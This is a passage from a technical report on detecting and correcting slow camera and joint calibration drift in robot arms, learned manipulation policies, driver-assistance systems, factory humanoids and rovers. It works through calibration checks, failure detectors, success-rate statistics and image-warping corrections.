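The residual at time t is eₜ, its normal average is ν, and k is a small allowance that stops noise from accumulating. Suppose k is 1 pixel, the alarm sounds when the sum g reaches 10, and a sag of a tenth of a degree raises the daily average residual by 1.5 pixels. The sum then grows by half a pixel a day, and the alarm sounds after 20 days. An alarm triggered by a single residual of 5 pixels would probably never sound.

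Once residuals grow, the software can search for parameter values that make them small again, but it has to adjust the right parameter. At one metre, a half-degree tilt and a sideways slide of 8.7 mm both shift the marker by 8 pixels. At half a metre, the tilt still shifts it by 8 pixels but the slide shifts it by 16, so the software needs images of the marker at several distances. If it only has images from one metre and corrects a tilt as if it were a slide, the correction works at one metre but leaves a 4.4 mm error at half a metre, as large as the original error there but in the opposite direction.

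### Recalibrating twelve cameras from ordinary driving

*SceneCalib* (Sen, Pang and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to cars with twelve cameras and a roof-mounted laser scanner, without markers or calibration boards. The software builds a map of the road and nearby surfaces from the laser scans, and finds points that appear in several camera images. For each point, it follows the line of sight from one camera to a surface in the map. It then predicts where that spot should appear in another image and measures the distance in pixels to where the point actually appears. If the stored camera poses are right, these distances are small.

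The software first adjusts each camera separately, discarding points that fit badly. It then adjusts the poses and lens parameters of all twelve cameras together to minimise the sum of the squared distances. It uses about five one-kilometre stretches from each recording, which provide between 200,000 and 2 million image points. The data comes from ordinary driving, but the software processes it after the drive.

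Sen and colleagues compared their automatic calibration with calibrations made in a garage before each drive, using 25 recordings from one car over two months. They started their software from camera poses that were wrong by up to half a degree and 5 cm. To score a calibration, they randomly changed each camera's position by up to 2 cm and its orientation by up to 0.2 degrees, and counted how often the change made the images agree better. By this measure, the automatic calibration matched or beat the garage calibration in every direction. It did about as well, or slightly worse, on 55 recordings from several cars in several countries over seven months.

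The score doesn't measure the remaining error in degrees, and nobody knew the true camera poses. Still, this is good evidence that software can correct a typical half-degree camera drift without a technician.

An arm has less information to recalibrate from. *Automatic Eye-in-Hand Calibration using EKF* describes a wrist camera that finds the same points in the scene after each planned movement and updates its estimated pose. *Online estimation of the hand-eye transformation from surgical scenes* (2023) estimates the camera's pose from video of surgical instruments. It reports an error of no more than a couple of millimetres and cites errors of 1 to 3 mm for conventional methods.

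Recalibration from ordinary robot video can be less precise. *Simulator-as-Proxy World Model for Robot Manipulation* (2026) fits the camera pose by matching a drawing of the robot to its outline in 20 frames. When the researchers refitted the pose using different frames from the same recordings, it changed by a median of 0.98 cm and 0.93 degrees. A single estimate is therefore too coarse to correct half a degree of drift, and using it could make the stored pose worse. Averaging estimates from many recordings would help if the errors are random.

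### What residuals can't reveal

Some movements contain no information about the parameter that the software is trying to estimate. For a wrist camera, calibration software commonly compares the gripper's movement between two images with the camera's movement. Let R_A and t_A be the gripper's rotation and displacement, t_B the camera's displacement, and R_X and t_X the camera's orientation and position on the wrist. These must satisfy

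(R_A − I)t_X = R_X t_B − t_A

where I is the identity matrix. Suppose the gripper always points straight down and turns only about its own vertical axis, n. A rotation leaves its own axis unchanged, so (R_A − I)n = 0, and adding any multiple of n to t_X leaves the equation just as well satisfied. The software could place the camera 5 cm too high on the wrist without increasing any residual. Roboticists call such a parameter unobservable. Many picking arms move in exactly this way. To make the camera's height observable, the arm has to tilt its wrist now and then, or the camera has to see a point on the gripper whose position is known.

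If the arm moves without turning, R_A equals I and the camera's position drops out of the equation. If it also moves along only one line, the camera's estimated orientation can turn about that line without changing the residuals. *Observability Investigation for Rotational Calibration of (Global-pose aided) VIO* (2025) proves a similar result for a camera paired with an inertial sensor, a combination many drones and cars use to track their motion.

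Yang, Geneva and colleagues (2022), in *Online Self-Calibration for Visual-Inertial Navigation Systems*, found that recalibrating a camera and inertial sensor during use improves accuracy when the motion is varied, but that uninformative motions can significantly harm it. They warn that ground and aerial vehicles can easily make such motions in normal use. One remedy is to leave a parameter unchanged when the data can't determine it. *Observability-Aware Intrinsic and Extrinsic Calibration of LiDAR-IMU Systems* (2022) reports that, with starting errors of about 3 degrees and 3 cm, this worked better than estimating everything. But if the stored value has drifted in a direction that the software leaves unchanged, the drift remains.

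Small residuals can also come from two errors that cancel. The marker check compares the camera with the joint readings, so it can't identify which is wrong. For example, the surgical software's estimate of the camera pose compensates for errors from the arm's joints. This improves the fit for the movements in the data, but the correction may be wrong elsewhere in the workspace.

Scale errors can be undetectable from camera images alone. Cho, Lee and Kwak (2026) point out in *3DROID* that images from moving or multiple cameras stay exactly the same if the whole scene and the distances between the cameras grow by the same factor. In the formula for u, multiplying both X and Z by 1.1 leaves u unchanged. Only a known length, such as one of the robot's own dimensions, can reveal the error.

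Finally, the software may fit the wrong kind of model. For example, wear might let a joint settle 0.1 degrees to one side or the other, depending on which way it last turned. Software that models this as a constant offset will find an average of zero and change nothing, although nearly every movement is off by 0.1 degrees. *Towards Spatial Trace with Reasoning in Vision-Language Models for Robotics* (2025) reports a larger error of this type in AgiBot World, a dataset of two-armed robots. In some recordings, the robot's base moved while the stored camera pose stayed fixed, and the researchers had to remove those recordings by hand.

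### Wrong camera poses in robot datasets

DROID, the dataset used to train π0.5-DROID, is rare evidence of how well people maintain calibration parameters. It contains 76,000 demonstrations from 564 scenes, recorded by laboratories that calibrated their cameras with printed markers.

Cho and colleagues took one recording from each of 225 combinations of laboratory, cameras and date. They compared the distance to points on the robot's surface, as measured by a stereo camera, with the distance predicted from the joint readings and the stored camera pose. A scene passed if at least 30 points were usable and the median ratio of the two distances was between 0.85 and 1.15. This test is loose because it allows an error of 15 cm at one metre. Only 80 of the 225 scenes passed with the original calibration, and 114 passed with a corrected one. Some scenes may have failed because too few points were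 usable, but in one scene the original calibration placed every tested point on the robot outside the image. Four of the 114 scenes that passed with the corrected calibration had lens parameters that were all zero, an error visible in the calibration file.

Other groups found similar problems. *CtRNet-X* (2024) compared the robot's real outline with the outline drawn from the original calibration in ten randomly chosen DROID recordings. The outlines' overlap was only 1.9 percent of the total area they covered, compared with 83.6 percent after recalibration. A result as low as 1.9 percent might also come from a misunderstanding about the file's coordinate system. DROID's maintainers describe the original calibrations as noisy and have published more accurate ones for about 36,000 recordings.

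These figures don't separate drift from calibrations that were wrong from the start, but the outline-fitting results from *Simulator-as-Proxy World Model for Robot Manipulation* suggest that some cameras did move. A recording passed if the two outlines shared at least 60 percent of their combined area. When each recording had its own fitted camera pose, 86 percent of 5,469 recordings passed, compared with 54 percent when all recordings from the same camera set-up shared one pose. Movement between recordings would explain the gap, although separate fits would score somewhat better even if the cameras had stayed still.

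DROID is weak evidence about working factories, because most people who train end-to-end policies on it never use the camera poses. A picking pipeline with an error of 15 cm would fail on its first day, and someone would correct it. DROID does show that writing a parameter down isn't enough to keep it accurate when nothing depends on it. It also shows that explicit parameters have the advantage of being repairable, since researchers could correct thousands of camera poses years later from the recordings alone. Researchers can recover parameters even when the original values are missing. *Render the Robot, Generate the World* (2026) recovers camera parameters for 45,345 demonstrations from three datasets released without camera poses.

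### Failure detectors for learned policies

Researchers have also built detectors that monitor a learned policy itself. Some use a small network to predict from the policy's internal activity whether the attempt will fail. Others measure how uncertain the policy is about its next action, how consistent successive action chunks are, or how unusual the current input is compared with past successes.

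Each detector produces a score, and an operator has to choose the threshold above which it raises an alarm. Developers often use conformal prediction to set this threshold from a sample of successful attempts. If the operator accepts false alarms in 10 percent of successful attempts, the threshold is roughly the score that 90 percent of the sample stays below. *FailureSpot* (2026) and *SAFECAST* (2026) both use a version in which the threshold changes during an attempt. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) notes that the false-alarm limit holds only if new attempts are exchangeable with the sample, which means roughly that they come from the same conditions. Drift changes those conditions, so the limit is no longer guaranteed.

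In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) tested how such detectors perform when conditions change. In simulation, they dimmed the lights, recoloured objects, moved the camera, made the robot's fingers more slippery or weakened its movements. They measured how often the detector scored a failed attempt higher than a successful one at the same task, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

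| Simulated tasks | Detector left unchanged | SAFE, based on internal features | Unusual inputs | Detector that keeps learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | 0.707 | 0.739 | 0.663 | 0.736 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 0.698 | 0.729 | 0.805 | 0.748 |
| LIBERO-Plus | 0.781 | 0.800 | 0.796 | 0.802 |
| LIBERO-Spatial, new starting conditions | 0.719 | 0.728 | 0.756 | 0.752 |
| LIBERO-Spatial, another policy | 0.663 | 0.603 | 0.629 | 0.656 |

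The last column shows the paper's own method, which adjusts only the final layer of the detector's network after each attempt, based on whether the attempt succeeded. On recordings from real arms, a detector that was not updated scored 0.62 on the task it had learned and 0.536 after a switch to another task or policy version. The detector that kept learning scored 0.656 after the switch.

If a detector's scores for failed and successful attempts follow bell curves of the same width, and the operator accepts false alarms on 10 percent of successful attempts, the values in the table correspond to catching roughly 18 to 47 percent of failures. The 0.656 on real arms corresponds to 24 percent. At that rate, if a robot with a 98 percent success rate made 1,000 attempts, the detector would catch about 5 of the 20 failures and raise 98 false alarms.

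Higher published detection rates should be interpreted carefully. In one set of simulated tasks, every failed attempt ran until the time limit, so Jadhav and colleagues could flag all the failures from elapsed time alone, with 10.1 percent false alarms. They therefore scored each attempt only up to the length of the shortest attempt at that task. A rule based on elapsed time would probably flag a failure too late for an operator to prevent it.

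None of this tests slow drift. The simulated conditions changed abruptly every 60 attempts, and the researchers scored attempts 21 to 60 after each change. Mittag and colleagues include gradual disturbances, but only within single runs of a simulated lunar lander. No one seems to have published a test of a VLA's failure detector as a camera or joint drifts over weeks.

A detector that keeps adapting could also hide slow drift. After each successful attempt, Jadhav and colleagues update the alarm threshold τ by

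τ ← τ + η(a − α)

where a is 1 if the detector raised a false alarm and 0 if it didn't, α is the accepted false-alarm rate of 10 percent, and η is a step size of 0.05. If drift gradually makes all scores higher, the threshold rises with them and the operator sees no increase in alarms. The rise in τ is itself a sign of change, however, so an engineer could plot it over the months.

Even a correct alarm doesn't identify the cause. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes a detector that is also meant to identify the type of failure. It was right 54 to 57 percent of the time on real-robot tasks it had seen in training and 13 to 22 percent of the time on new ones, where guessing would give 20 percent. A technician who knew the type of failure, such as a missed grasp, still wouldn't know whether the camera or a joint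 had moved.

### Counting failures

An operator can also monitor the policy's success rate instead of its internal activity. This works with any system, but detecting drift this way takes longer as the robot becomes more reliable.

Suppose the normal success rate is p₀, and the operator wants an 80 percent chance of noticing a fall to p₁, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. With the usual normal approximation, the number of attempts needed is

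n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

| Fall in success rate | Attempts needed | Expected failures in those attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | 69 | 14 |
| 98% to 96% | 390 | 16 |
| 99% to 98% | 790 | 16 |
| 99.9% to 99.8% | 8,000 | 16 |

In each row the failure rate doubles, and the operator has to see about 15 failures to be reasonably sure of the change. This takes longer when the robot is more reliable. An arm that makes ten picks a minute gets through 8,000 attempts in about 13 hours, but a household robot that does 20 tasks a day needs more than a year.

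Operators usually need more attempts than the formula gives, because it assumes that they know the normal success rate exactly. According to NVIDIA's description of RoboLab, a simulated benchmark, a policy that succeeds in 90 percent of 70 attempts could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 80.5 to 95.9 percent. After 1,030 attempts, the range is still 88.0 to 91.8 percent. To detect a fall from 98 to 96 percent without knowing the starting rate, an operator would need about 900 attempts from before the change and 900 from after it. Repeating the test after every attempt also raises the false alarm rate above the planned 5 percent, unless the operator uses a method designed for continuous monitoring, such as CUSUM.

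Success rates also don't measure drift that the robot still tolerates. The marker check could detect a tilt of a twentieth of a degree in about 40 images. At that tilt, the sag moves each pick by less than a millimetre and causes hardly any failures.

The marker check doesn't require a modular pipeline, either. An arm controlled by a VLA still has joint readings and a camera, so an engineer can record the camera's pose when the demonstrations are made and keep checking it, even though the policy never uses the pose. Cho and colleagues' distance test on DROID is this kind of check, applied to recordings used to train end-to-end policies. An engineer can therefore detect camera or joint drift equally early with either design. Assumptions that nobody can express as a prediction, such as how a learned network responds to a fading lamp, remain hard to monitor in both.

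### Correcting the parameter, the policy or the image

When the check shows that the camera has tilted, a technician can store the new pose in a modular pipeline, without any demonstrations or training. With an end-to-end policy, the simplest repair is often to put the camera back. The technician can use the recorded camera pose here too, adjusting the bracket until the residuals return to normal. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends repairing and recalibrating a loose camera mount, and collecting new demonstrations only for problems such as an unfamiliar object that the robot sees correctly but keeps failing to handle. Restoring the original position doesn't work for a worn gearbox or a camera that had to be replaced with a different model.

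Fine-tuning takes more work. In *AnyCamVLA*, Heo, Woo and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 demonstrations for each of four tasks on a real arm and fine-tuned π0.5 for 10,000 steps. A company that did the same after a camera moved would need new demonstrations for every task the robot performs. In simulation, when Heo and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on new views of only one task out of ten, it got worse at handling new views in the other nine. Success from the original viewpoint fell as training went on, whether they used one, five or all ten tasks. That loss matters less while the camera stays in its new position, but it becomes a problem if someone later moves it back.

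Their own method leaves the policy unchanged and corrects the image. At each step, a separate network takes the current images, the current camera poses and the training camera poses, and generates the images the training cameras would have seen. The policy acts on those images. CamVLA keeps the original image and estimates the hand-eye transform. The table shows average success in LIBERO after Heo and colleagues moved the external camera by three amounts. The largest shifts reached 15 cm and 60 degrees.

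| Version of π0.5 | Small shift | Medium shift | Large shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 92.4% | 72.2% | 45.0% |
| Fine-tuned on many views | 87.6% | 87.9% | 86.2% |
| Unchanged, with generated training views | 96.4% | 94.8% | 92.5% |

For small shifts, which are closest to slow drift, the unchanged policy did better than the fine-tuned one. Retraining as soon as a monitor detects a slight drop in performance could therefore do more harm than the drop itself.

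Generating the images takes about 37 milliseconds for two views on a high-end graphics card, which is fast enough for a policy that runs ten times a second. The network has 171 million parameters, compared with the policy's 3.3 billion. In simulation, Heo and colleagues had to fine-tune it on images of 491 scenes, each from 64 viewpoints. Without fine-tuning, success on the longest tasks averaged 33.2 percent, worse than the 49.0 percent without any correction. Collecting these images required no demonstrations, and on the real arm the network worked without fine-tuning. The method can fail when large parts of the scene are hidden, or when it has only one camera and the training view is far away.

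AnyCamVLA's main weakness against slow drift is that it needs the current camera pose. Heo and colleagues assume that someone measures this once during set-up. If the camera bracket then sags and nobody updates the stored pose, the network still uses the old one, and the generated images contain the same error as the originals. They report no test with an outdated pose. HOMEWARD, similar software from Lyu and colleagues, estimates the camera's movement itself but by default ignores turns of less than half a degree.

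For a camera that tilts in place, the image can be corrected without a network. Let x be a pixel in the original view, written as a list of three numbers, K the matrix of the camera's lens parameters, and R the rotation caused by the tilt. The same point now appears at

x′ = KRK⁻¹x

up to an overall scale that doesn't affect its position in the image. The distance to the point doesn't appear in the equation, so the software can shift every pixel back without knowing the shape of the scene. Only a strip about 8 pixels wide at the edge would be missing after a half-degree tilt. Heo and colleagues tested a different image warp, which treats the whole scene as flat, and it did worse than no correction. But their cameras also changed position, which shifts near and far objects by different amounts. For a sagging bracket, the simple correction should work well, provided that the software knows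 the angle. An end-to-end policy with this correction in front of it would be almost as easy to repair as the pipeline.

### Learning from a robot that has drifted

A policy could also keep learning after deployment. Jadhav and colleagues describe several systems that periodically retrain a policy using recent attempts, corrections from human operators, or reinforcement learning. In principle, such a policy would adapt to wear and camera drift without anyone having to diagnose them.

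A policy that trains on its own movements risks learning from behaviour that drift has already degraded. Suppose a sagging camera makes an arm grasp 8 mm off centre. Each new image is then paired with a motion that contains the same 8 mm error, so the policy learns only what it already does.

Retraining a policy on only its successful grasps corrects drift slowly. Suppose grasps are 8 mm off centre on average, with a standard deviation of 5 mm, and fail if they are more than 12.5 mm off. About 82 percent succeed, and these are still 6.4 mm off centre on average. Learning to reproduce them removes only a fifth of the error, and another round removes about 1 mm more. If the bracket sags faster than retraining corrects the error, the error grows even while most grasps still succeed. An operator who moves the gripper to the centre of the object provides the full correction in each demonstration,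 but this requires someone to watch the robot and intervene.

Continued learning can also hide that a part needs repair, as compensating controllers on walking robots can. Keeping the calibration check separate from learning reduces this risk, as long as nobody resets the check's reference pose every time the policy is retrained.

Testing adds work to every change to the policy's weights. *Physical AI* recommends new physical trials under the conditions that caused the failures, on tasks that worked before, and across the normal range of operating conditions. A company needs about 390 attempts at a task to have an 80 percent chance of noticing that retraining has lowered the task's success rate from 98 to 96 percent. A robot with ten tasks would need 3,900 attempts after each update. By contrast, a technician who has changed a camera pose in a pipeline can check the new value with a few dozen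 images and a short run of test picks.

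## Robots and vehicles kept in service for months or years

Humanoid robots have worked in car factories for months, and cars have driven with learned networks for years. But the companies keep repairing the hardware and updating the software, so a high success rate after a year doesn't show that the original policy tolerated a year of drift.

### Two factory trials

Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes an 11-month deployment of the company's Figure 02 humanoid at BMW's plant in Spartanburg. The deployment used two robots, according to Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025). They took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed them on a welding fixture. Figure reports more than 1,250 hours of operation and more than 90,000 parts loaded.

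The robots ran ten-hour shifts, so 1,250 hours is about 125 shifts, or 25 working weeks for one robot. If the total combines both robots' hours, each worked about half that. The record therefore covers at most about six months of daily wear, not eleven.

The task left little room for calibration errors. The robot had to place parts within 5 mm in two seconds, and a half-degree error in a camera's orientation shifts the apparent position of an object half a metre away by 4.4 mm. Figure says it built field-calibration tools to make performance consistent across robots, but doesn't say how often anyone used them.

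The company published targets for success but no measured success rate. Its targets were to load all three parts correctly in more than 99 percent of cycles per shift, with no human interventions. The company mentions logged interventions, so there were evidently some, but it does not give a count.

Figure could probably tell whether performance declined. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts took 30,000 cycles, or about 24 an hour. At that pace, a fall in the success rate from 99 to 98 percent would show up within three or four shifts. A weekly success rate, published with the dates of repairs and software updates, would be much more informative than the total number of parts.

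The most common hardware failure was in the forearm, where heat, tight packaging and three joints made the design difficult. In the next model, Figure removed a circuit board that relayed messages to the wrist, along with the moving cables. A board or cable is more likely to fail suddenly than to drift slowly. But replacing a forearm can change the joint offsets, so the repair may require recalibration.

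The policy in Xiaomi's trial was clearly learned. ChinaEVHome's *Xiaomi Humanoid Robot Hits 90.2% Success Rate in Auto Factory Pilot* (2026) reports that the company used its own VLA and a second network that refines grasps by touch. The task was to install self-tapping nuts on both sides of a part at once, with a 76-second cycle. TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot 'Interns' Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test* (2026) says two robots took part in the three-hour trial in March.

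Three hours allow about 142 cycles. If each cycle counts once toward the reported 90.2 percent success rate, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 84 to 94 percent. TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026) reports that the rate had reached 98 percent by July, one percentage point below the rate for human workers. The improvement is probably real, but it followed what TechNode calls four months of iteration. Humanoid.guide's *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task* notes that Xiaomi didn't name the robot model or give the cycle time, uptime, level of autonomy or number of parts handled.

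| Question | Figure at BMW | Xiaomi |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company report success over time? | No, only targets | Two figures, four months apart |
| Did it retrain the policy? | Not stated | It iterated for four months, without details |
| Did it recalibrate the cameras? | It built tools to do so | Not stated |
| Did it service the hardware? | It reports forearm failures | Not stated |

### Why a good record can mislead

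Xiaomi's 7.8-point rise combines the gains from four months of engineering with any losses from four months of drift. The rise would be the same whether engineering added 12 points and drift removed about 4, or engineering added 7.8 and drift removed none. Xiaomi could have separated the two effects by rerunning the March policy on the same robot in July.

Maintenance also limits how much drift a robot accumulates. Suppose a camera sags by 0.1 degrees a month. After a year without maintenance it is 1.2 degrees out, but if a technician resets it every month, the error never exceeds 0.1 degrees. A year of good results would then amount to twelve one-month tests, whether the robot uses a learned policy or a modular pipeline.

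Robots that fail also tend to drop out of the data. Suppose a company starts with ten robots that each succeed 98 percent of the time, and during the year four fall to 85 percent and go back for repair. If the company averages only the robots still at work, it can report 98 percent every month. The same selection applies to whole projects, since companies have more reason to announce a successful pilot than an abandoned one.

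The university records described earlier share some of these problems. The Cassie team left its walking policy unchanged for 492 days, which rules out retraining as an explanation, but didn't measure how worn the robot was.

### Running one policy around the clock

Automated testing could provide the missing record. In *AutoEval*, Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) built test stations that run a policy on a WidowX arm day and night, detect whether each attempt succeeded and reset the scene. They built the system to compare policies because testing by hand is slow. A full evaluation of OpenVLA had taken more than 2,500 attempts and over 100 hours of human work.

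The station itself uses two learned networks. A vision-language model, fine-tuned on about 1,000 images, checks the scene after each attempt, for example to determine whether the drawer is open. A second policy, trained on about 100 demonstrations, undoes what the tested policy did. The software also keeps the arm within a safe area, checks the motors and restarts any that have failed. If repeated restarts or resets don't work, it notifies a person on call.

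The stations completed about 500 attempts in 24 hours and needed human help three times. At that rate, running an unchanged policy for less than a day would be enough to detect a fall in its success rate from 98 to 96 percent. An engineer who ran the same policy once a week, between tests of new ones, could plot how its success rate changed as the arm wore. Long records of one unchanged VLA are hard to find, although such a station could produce such a record with little extra work.

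The station's camera and arm would be drifting as well, which could distort the measurement. Let s be the true success rate, a the share of successes that the judging network recognises, and b the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. The measured rate is

m = as + b(1 − s)

With s = 0.9, a = 0.98 and b = 0.02, the measured rate is 88.4 percent. If the camera sags and the judging network starts to miss one success in ten, a falls to 0.9 and the measured rate falls to 81.2 percent, even though the policy works as well as before. A worse reset policy would also make the starting positions harder or easier. To catch such errors, a person could label a sample of the final images each month and occasionally reset the scene by hand.

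The system also needs three interventions a day, so it is still far from unattended service. One intervention per 167 attempts is rare for a laboratory, but it adds up to about 1,100 a year. Zhou and colleagues give an object falling out of the workspace as an example of a problem the station can't fix by itself, so many of these interventions may be unrelated to drift.

### Straightening the image before the network sees it

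Driving systems have a better-documented way to handle slow camera drift. Some estimate the camera's orientation while the car drives, then warp the images to look as if they came from a standard camera. The learned network receives only the warped images.

One of these systems is openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software from comma.ai that runs on a device users attach to the windscreen. According to *openpilot 0.11*, the company has shipped driving models trained end to end, without lane lines or other hand-coded features, since 2021. Users mount the device at slightly different angles, so the software must correct for its orientation even when nothing has drifted.

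The correction starts from the fact that a car on a straight road moves in the direction it is pointing. thomasfermi, an online guide to driving algorithms, explains that software can compare successive images to estimate how the camera moved, a method called visual odometry. Let the displacement in the camera's coordinates be t_x to the right, t_y down and t_z forward. For small angles, in radians, the camera points

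- to the right of the car's direction by −t_x/t_z
- above the car's direction by t_y/t_z

If a car drives 10 metres straight ahead but also appears to move 87 mm to the left in its camera's coordinates, the camera points half a degree to the right. The software can estimate this angle without a calibration board or technician, and the estimate improves as it averages over more driving.

The software then builds the standard image with the same kind of warp that can correct a tilted camera over a bin. For each pixel x in the standard image, it finds the corresponding pixel x′ in the camera's image:

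x′ = K_c R K_s⁻¹ x

R is again the rotation between the two views. K_s holds the lens parameters of the standard camera and K_c holds those of the real one, so one network can also work with cameras that have different lenses.

A small uncorrected change in the camera's angle would affect steering. Suppose a simple controller aims for the centre of the lane 20 metres ahead, and its camera has turned by half a degree. When the car is in the middle of the lane, that point appears 17 cm to one side of straight ahead. The controller steers until the point appears straight ahead, which leaves the car 17 cm off centre. Feedback can't remove this error, because the controller measures no error once the car settles there. A driving network can also use the lane markings beside the car, so its error might be smaller.

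Roll is the one camera angle that straight driving leaves unknown, because if the camera rolls about the direction of travel, the car still appears to move straight ahead. According to NVIDIA's documentation for its self-calibration software, estimating roll requires turns. openpilot's software assumes the roll is zero and doesn't correct the image for it, according to *selfdrive.locationd package*, part of its documentation.

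openpilot's network therefore has to tolerate roll by itself. It probably learns to, because comma.ai trains its simulator on 2.5 million minutes of driving video from its users, whose devices presumably sit at various roll angles. On this reading, openpilot corrects two angles explicitly and relies on varied data for the third.

The same documentation lists tests that check whether the calibrator rejects measurements when the car is slow or turning, or when the measurements vary too much. Because of this filtering, a car driven mostly in slow city traffic provides little usable data. Another test covers an automatic reset of the calibration.

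openpilot also estimates parameters that affect the car's response after the network has chosen a path. They include the steering ratio, the stiffness of the tyres and the offset of the steering-angle sensor, some of which change over the life of a car. Suppose the steering wheel's true zero is 2 degrees from the stored one, the ratio is 15 to 1, and the axles are 2.7 metres apart. The front wheels are then 0.13 degrees out, and without correction the car would move about 1.1 metres sideways over 50 metres. This is the car's equivalent of a wrong joint zero in a robot arm.

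The driving network is prepared for some remaining error too. *openpilot 0.11* describes adding delays, steering errors and other disturbances during training in the learned simulator, which resembles dynamics randomization. The network also receives two seconds of past images, which may let it detect how the car responds.

### Tesla's version

Tesla has described a similar method. At its AI Day in 2021, Andrej Karpathy said that all the company's cars were "slightly cockeyed in a slightly different way", according to a transcript published by pharath, *Tesla AI day 2021*. His team could have given the network each camera's calibration as an extra input, as Jiang and colleagues did for robot arms, but he said that transforming the images to look as if they came from a common virtual camera worked much better.

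Karpathy showed the average of many images taken from the same camera position on different cars. The average was blurred before the transformation, because the cameras pointed in slightly different directions, and sharp after it. This shows that the transformation aligned the camera views, but he gave no figures for how much it improved driving.

The network he described located lanes, kerbs and other vehicles in three dimensions. The patent *Vision-based machine learning model for autonomous driving with adjustable virtual camera* describes much the same arrangement and says a separate planning engine may use the output. Under this report's definition, such a system is a modular pipeline with a large learned part, whereas openpilot's driving network is end to end. The same correction therefore works on the input to either design.

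The patent gives three reasons for the correction: manufacturing tolerances, differences in how people use their cars, and different vehicle models that run the same network with their cameras at different positions or angles. How drivers use a car can change a camera's orientation even if the mount stays rigid. If luggage lowers the rear of a car by 30 mm and the axles are 2.7 metres apart, the forward-facing cameras tip up by 0.6 degrees and the rear-facing ones tip down by the same amount. This is slightly more than the median drift in the camera caps. *A Generic Vehicle to Sensor Calibration Framework* (Hu, 2025) lists such shifts in load, along with collisions and replaced parts, as reasons to recalibrate frequently.

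Tesla's *Cameras*, a page of the Model 3 owner's manual, says that camera calibration usually takes 20 to 25 miles of driving and needs clearly visible markings in the car's own lane and the lanes beside it. Features that depend on the cameras stay disabled until calibration is complete. The company's service guide, *Vehicle Cameras and Autopilot*, allows up to 100 miles and says that some replaced cameras also need a separate check of their pitch.

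If a camera on a Tesla has shifted, for example after a new windscreen, the owner has to clear the old calibration through the car's menu. According to the service guide, this reduces or eliminates the risk of unwanted behaviour from Autopilot, the driver-assistance system. This works after a repair, which owners remember, but they can't see that a camera has turned by half a degree over two years. The manuals don't explain whether a calibrated car keeps updating its values, and repeated calibration is optional in the patent.

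None of this is a controlled test of drift. comma.ai and Tesla haven't published how well their networks drive when the calibration is off by half a degree, or how far the cameras on their older cars have moved. The records do show that companies with learned driving networks chose to keep explicit camera parameters, even though they have far more varied data than any robot-arm laboratory. The warp corrects only rotation, so it can't correct for a change in the camera's height, a dirty lens or a faded image.

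### Rovers and service robots

NASA's Mars rovers are the best-known modular robots to have operated for years without a technician on site. Opportunity landed in January 2004 for a mission planned to last 90 Martian days and kept working until a dust storm in June 2018. Its software had separate parts, with defined inputs and outputs, that built maps from stereo images and used them to plan short drives.

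The rovers' failures were often mechanical. The right front wheel of Spirit, Opportunity's twin, stopped working in 2006, and the team mostly drove the rover backwards after that, dragging the wheel. Curiosity's thin aluminium wheels developed holes within about a year and a half of its landing in 2012. Its team began photographing the wheels regularly, chose smoother routes and later sent up software that adjusts the speed of each wheel to reduce the load on it.

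A rover can also compare two estimates of how far it has driven, one from wheel rotation and one from visual odometry. In soft sand the wheels turn but the rover hardly moves, so the difference between the estimates grows. Drivers can tell the rover to stop when the difference passes a limit, before it digs itself in.

These records provide little evidence about which architecture tolerates drift better, because engineers on Earth examined the data and wrote new commands throughout each mission. They could spend days on a problem that would have to be solved in seconds on a production line. The explicit parts did make it easier for them to work around a broken wheel on another planet. If the rover had used a single learned network, they might have had to retrain it to drive while dragging a wheel.

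Service robots have shorter records and more contact with people. In the European STRANDS project, mobile robots with conventional maps and planners worked in an office and a care home for a combined 104 days and covered 116 km. The project considered a robot's continuous service over when the robot needed unplanned help from an expert. This is stricter than counting total operating hours, because a robot that needs an engineer's help every morning can still accumulate thousands of hours.

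### Working without a technician

A household robot has no maintenance crew, and its owner may not know that it has a calibration file. To work for years, it needs a stable reference to check its calibration against. openpilot uses the car's direction of travel, Tesla uses lane markings, and the rovers compare motion estimates from their wheels and cameras. A household arm could test its camera every night by looking at a printed mark on its charging station, then test the camera and joints together by touching the mark with its gripper.

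The reference can also change. Lane markings fade, and someone may move the charging station, so the robot's software must account for the ways the reference can be wrong. If the gripper and the mark on the station appear displaced by the same amount, the camera has probably moved. If only the mark appears displaced, someone has probably moved the station or the robot's base.

Automatic correction makes a log more important because it can hide a failing part. Suppose the camera's bracket loosens by 0.02 degrees a week and the software corrects the stored orientation every night. The robot keeps working, and nobody notices the loose bracket until the camera falls off. A log of the nightly corrections would show a steady trend months earlier, and the software could alert the owner to tighten a screw. The log should also include the software version, since a new policy can raise the success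 rate while the hardware declines.

The robot also has to decide what to do when it can't correct an error. Tesla's cars disable the affected features until calibration is complete, and a rover stops and waits for instructions. An arm could stop only the tasks that need more accuracy than it currently has. If the camera's orientation might be wrong by one degree, an object half a metre away could be 8.7 mm from its estimated position. The arm couldn't then reliably place a part within 5 mm, but it could still pick up a cup with 20 mm to spare on each side. It could keep carrying cups, slow down and take a second image near each object, and leave the precise work until someone has repaired the mount.

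An engineer can easily set such limits for a modular pipeline by calculating how a calibration error affects the position of the gripper. For an end-to-end policy, the limits have to come from tests like those that moved the camera in small steps, repeated for each task. The company could run these tests before it sells the robot and store the permitted errors for each task in a table, but it would have to repeat the tests whenever it updated the policy.
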